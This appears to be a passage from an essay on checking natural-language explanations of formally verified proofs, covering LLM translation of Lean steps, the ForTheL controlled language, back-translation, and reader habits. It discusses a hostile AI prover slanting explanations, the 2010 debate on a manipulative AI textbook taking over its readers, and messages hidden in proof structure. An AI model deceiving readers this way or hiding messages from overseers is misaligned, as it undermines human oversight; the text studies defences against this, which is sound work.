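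Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, combined fixed rules with a language model. They wrote sentence templates for each Lean tactic, with gaps for details such as the goal before and after the step. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, filled the gaps using a library of plain-language descriptions of Lean's definitions and theorems. One of the three then judged 1,242 translated steps from 38 proofs.

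| What the model was given | Correct | False information | Too little information | Unnecessary material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Templates only | 83.1% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Library only | 54.0% | 2.5% | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Neither | 53.2% | 3.5% | 18.4% | 24.5% |

Under 1 per cent of the steps in each row still contained untranslated Lean. The templates made the model's explanations more complete and kept them to the point, but also led to more false statements, because more detailed sentences leave more room for mistakes.

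The proofs in the test averaged about 33 steps. At an error rate of 5 per cent per step, only about 17 per cent of translations of that length would have no false steps, if errors were independent. Someone would have to check nearly every translation, although checking a sentence against one formal step is much quicker than checking an argument from scratch.

Next, the model had to condense the steps into a readable proof. When it summarised all the steps at once, its versions of 4 of 17 textbook proofs contained reasoning that was not in the original, serious inconsistencies, or both. When it summarised each part separately and then combined the summaries, Hattrori and colleagues found no significant departures from the originals, and the text scored 86 per cent for covering the key points. Seventeen proofs is a small sample. A method that failed on one proof in ten would have about a one-in-six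 chance of producing no failures in 17.

Newer models would probably do better on both tests. But even a system that uses fixed rules to turn each step into a sentence needs judgement to decide which sentences matter enough to include in a summary. If a language model makes those decisions, it can slant the summary.

### English that a machine can parse

A controlled language is a restricted form of English that a program can read without guessing. Wirtz (2026), in *Autoformalizations in Naproche with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis, describes Naproche, a proof assistant that accepts proofs written in a language of this kind called ForTheL. The plant theorem would look roughly like this:

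```
Theorem. Let t be a natural number such that t =< 50.
Then 2 * t =< 100.
```

Naproche turns each sentence into a logical formula and checks that the proof supports it. "Let t be a natural number" introduces a variable and an assumption, while a sentence beginning with "Then" makes a claim that needs proof. In Lean, a comment can stop matching the theorem beside it, but Naproche checks the same ForTheL sentences that people read.

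A second writer could explain a stripped Lean proof by writing the argument in ForTheL, and Naproche would reject any step that didn't follow. The explanation might differ from the Lean proof, but that would matter less than usual because the explanation would itself be a checked proof.

Writers give up some freedom in return. Wirtz translates part of a university lecture on the natural numbers into ForTheL, and has to declare even zero as a separate object before using it. Induction, which proves something for all natural numbers by moving from each number to the next, is usually stated in terms of every possible property of a number. ForTheL can't express that directly, so Wirtz uses a built-in substitute.

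Names can still mislead in controlled English. An author can define a "safe" controller as one whose output is at most 100 and then prove in flawless ForTheL that the controller is safe. That claim is more tempting to believe in English than in Lean. A trusted person should therefore choose the vocabulary. Readers should also look for added axioms, because a ForTheL text may contain them.

### Translating the explanation back

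For an explanation in ordinary English, another check is to translate its claims back into formal language and compare them with the original. Here are two possible descriptions of the plant theorem:

| Sentence in the explanation | Formal version | Matches the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| "The output never exceeds 100." | For every t, 2t ≤ 100 | No, it fails at t = 51 |
| "Inputs up to 50 give outputs up to 100." | For every t, if t ≤ 50 then 2t ≤ 100 | Yes |

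A sentence such as "The plant can run unsupervised" cannot be stated formally in a file that does not define the plant, so the program should mark it as unsupported or remove it.

Any two theorems are logically equivalent, because both are true. A strong prover could therefore confirm that Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, so a proof of equivalence would not show whether an explanation was accurate. The comparison program should accept two statements only if they match after it unfolds the definitions or makes a few simple rearrangements. A program this strict will also reject some good explanations that express the theorem in an unusual way.

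The system that translates back can hide a mistake as well. Suppose the explanation reads "Doubling keeps the output within 100" and omits the condition `t ≤ 50`. A model that has seen many similar theorems might add the condition, and the check would pass a sentence that misleads people. Using a different model from the one that wrote the explanation helps a little. Hiding the original theorem from the translator helps more, although the translator could still guess a common condition.

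*LeanSide* (2026) evaluates a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 such proofs from its user studies and judged 56 fully correct, 57 to contain at least one wrong step, and 24 correct but incomplete. The system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, a false alarm rate of 27 per cent. *LeanSide* also reports a very low false-positive rate for the faulty and incomplete proofs, which presumably means that few of them passed.

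That balance is useful for explanations of verified theorems, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time while a missed error reaches every reader. But the people in these studies were not trying to get a misleading sentence past the system. A hostile writer would have reason to look for sentences that the system misreads.

### The textbook passed from reader to reader

In 2010, commenters on Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* debated whether rewriting a hostile AI's work could make it safe to read. One proposed that the AI write a textbook on building a friendly AI. Several "generations" of researchers would then each write a new textbook for the next, so that "any brittle manipulation patterns contained in the original break."

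Christiano did not think this would be enough. He replied that if a textbook could take control of its reader, it could also make that reader write a similarly destructive textbook for the next researcher. Another commenter answered that a reader under its control would still have only ordinary human intelligence. The commenter argued that "super-cunning existential-risk malevolence isn't transitive", and that other people should be able to detect and isolate the damaged volunteers.

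The two sides were thinking of different kinds of influence. Rewriting a text removes messages hidden in its exact wording and persuasion that depends on superhuman skill with language. It can easily leave a false belief in place, because somebody who sincerely thinks the plant can run unsupervised will repeat that in their own words and may defend it well without unusual cunning.

If each new author independently had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a false claim and removing it, the claim would survive five rewrites about 17 per cent of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because an argument that convinced one expert will probably convince the next, who also sees that a respected colleague accepted it.

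If the first author starts from a stripped proof and never reads the AI's prose, the sentence about running unsupervised enters the chain only if that author invents it. Later authors can go back to the same formal proof instead of relying on the previous textbook. Two authors can also work separately and then compare their explanations. If only one claims that the theorem covers the whole plant, the other can ask which line of the proof supports that claim.

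Having humans write the explanation weakens Christiano's objection a good deal. The AI could still try to influence these authors through the structure of the proof, but it wouldn't choose any of the words they read. An AI author, however, might decode a message in the structure and act on it. Rewriting also doesn't help with a dangerous truth, because an honest author will explain that too.

The method only works for the parts of a textbook that are theorems. Much of a textbook on friendly AI would be about what "friendly" should mean and which assumptions about the world are reasonable. A commenter in the same discussion said he would not trust such a book even from human experts with good motives: "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." A formal proof doesn't establish which axioms to choose, so authors who start from one would have to work that out for themselves.

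### How to read an explanation

Readers can also protect themselves by studying the formal statement before the explanation and writing down, in their own words, what it establishes, what it assumes and one case it doesn't cover. For the plant theorem, a reader might write "If the input is at most 50, its double is at most 100. The theorem doesn't cover an input of 51." They can then read the explanation and look for differences from what they wrote.

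Some evidence for deciding first comes from a different setting. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient changes for a meal with advice from an AI system. They tried several ways of making people think before accepting the advice, including having them choose before seeing it. As a group, these measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply giving them the system's explanations did. People tended to dislike the versions that protected them best, so busy operators may skip this step unless their software requires it.

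A second practice is to stop after each line of a proof and explain why it follows from the lines before. In three experiments reported in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014), undergraduates briefly trained in this technique understood proofs better than those who were not. The proofs were ordinary, so the experiments don't show whether the technique helps people notice a deliberately misleading step. It seems likely to help when a step doesn't follow, and less likely to help when every step is valid but a sentence about what the theorem means is misleading.

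Readers can test such a sentence by looking for the formal statement that supports it. Tables like Sothanaphan's and ticks like those in the Erdős paper make this quick. The mathematicians who use them have not reported whether readers follow the links, and a tick whose link nobody follows could make the surrounding prose look more reliable than it is.

It may also help to hide the author's name and the words "formally verified" until readers have judged the explanation. In experiments by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, a famous name made doubtful arguments more persuasive. But the experiments measured the effect of showing a name, not a verification label. Hiding the label could also make readers waste time doubting a theorem that has already been proved. A better compromise is to tell readers that the theorem is verified and hide only the explanation's author.

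Readers who have done all this may still want to read the prover's explanation. If the prover is honest, its explanation may give the simplest way to think about the proof, which a second writer could easily miss. These readers already have a separate account of the theorem, so they can treat the prover's explanation as a suggestion to check. They can question any claim that neither the formal statement nor the other account supports.
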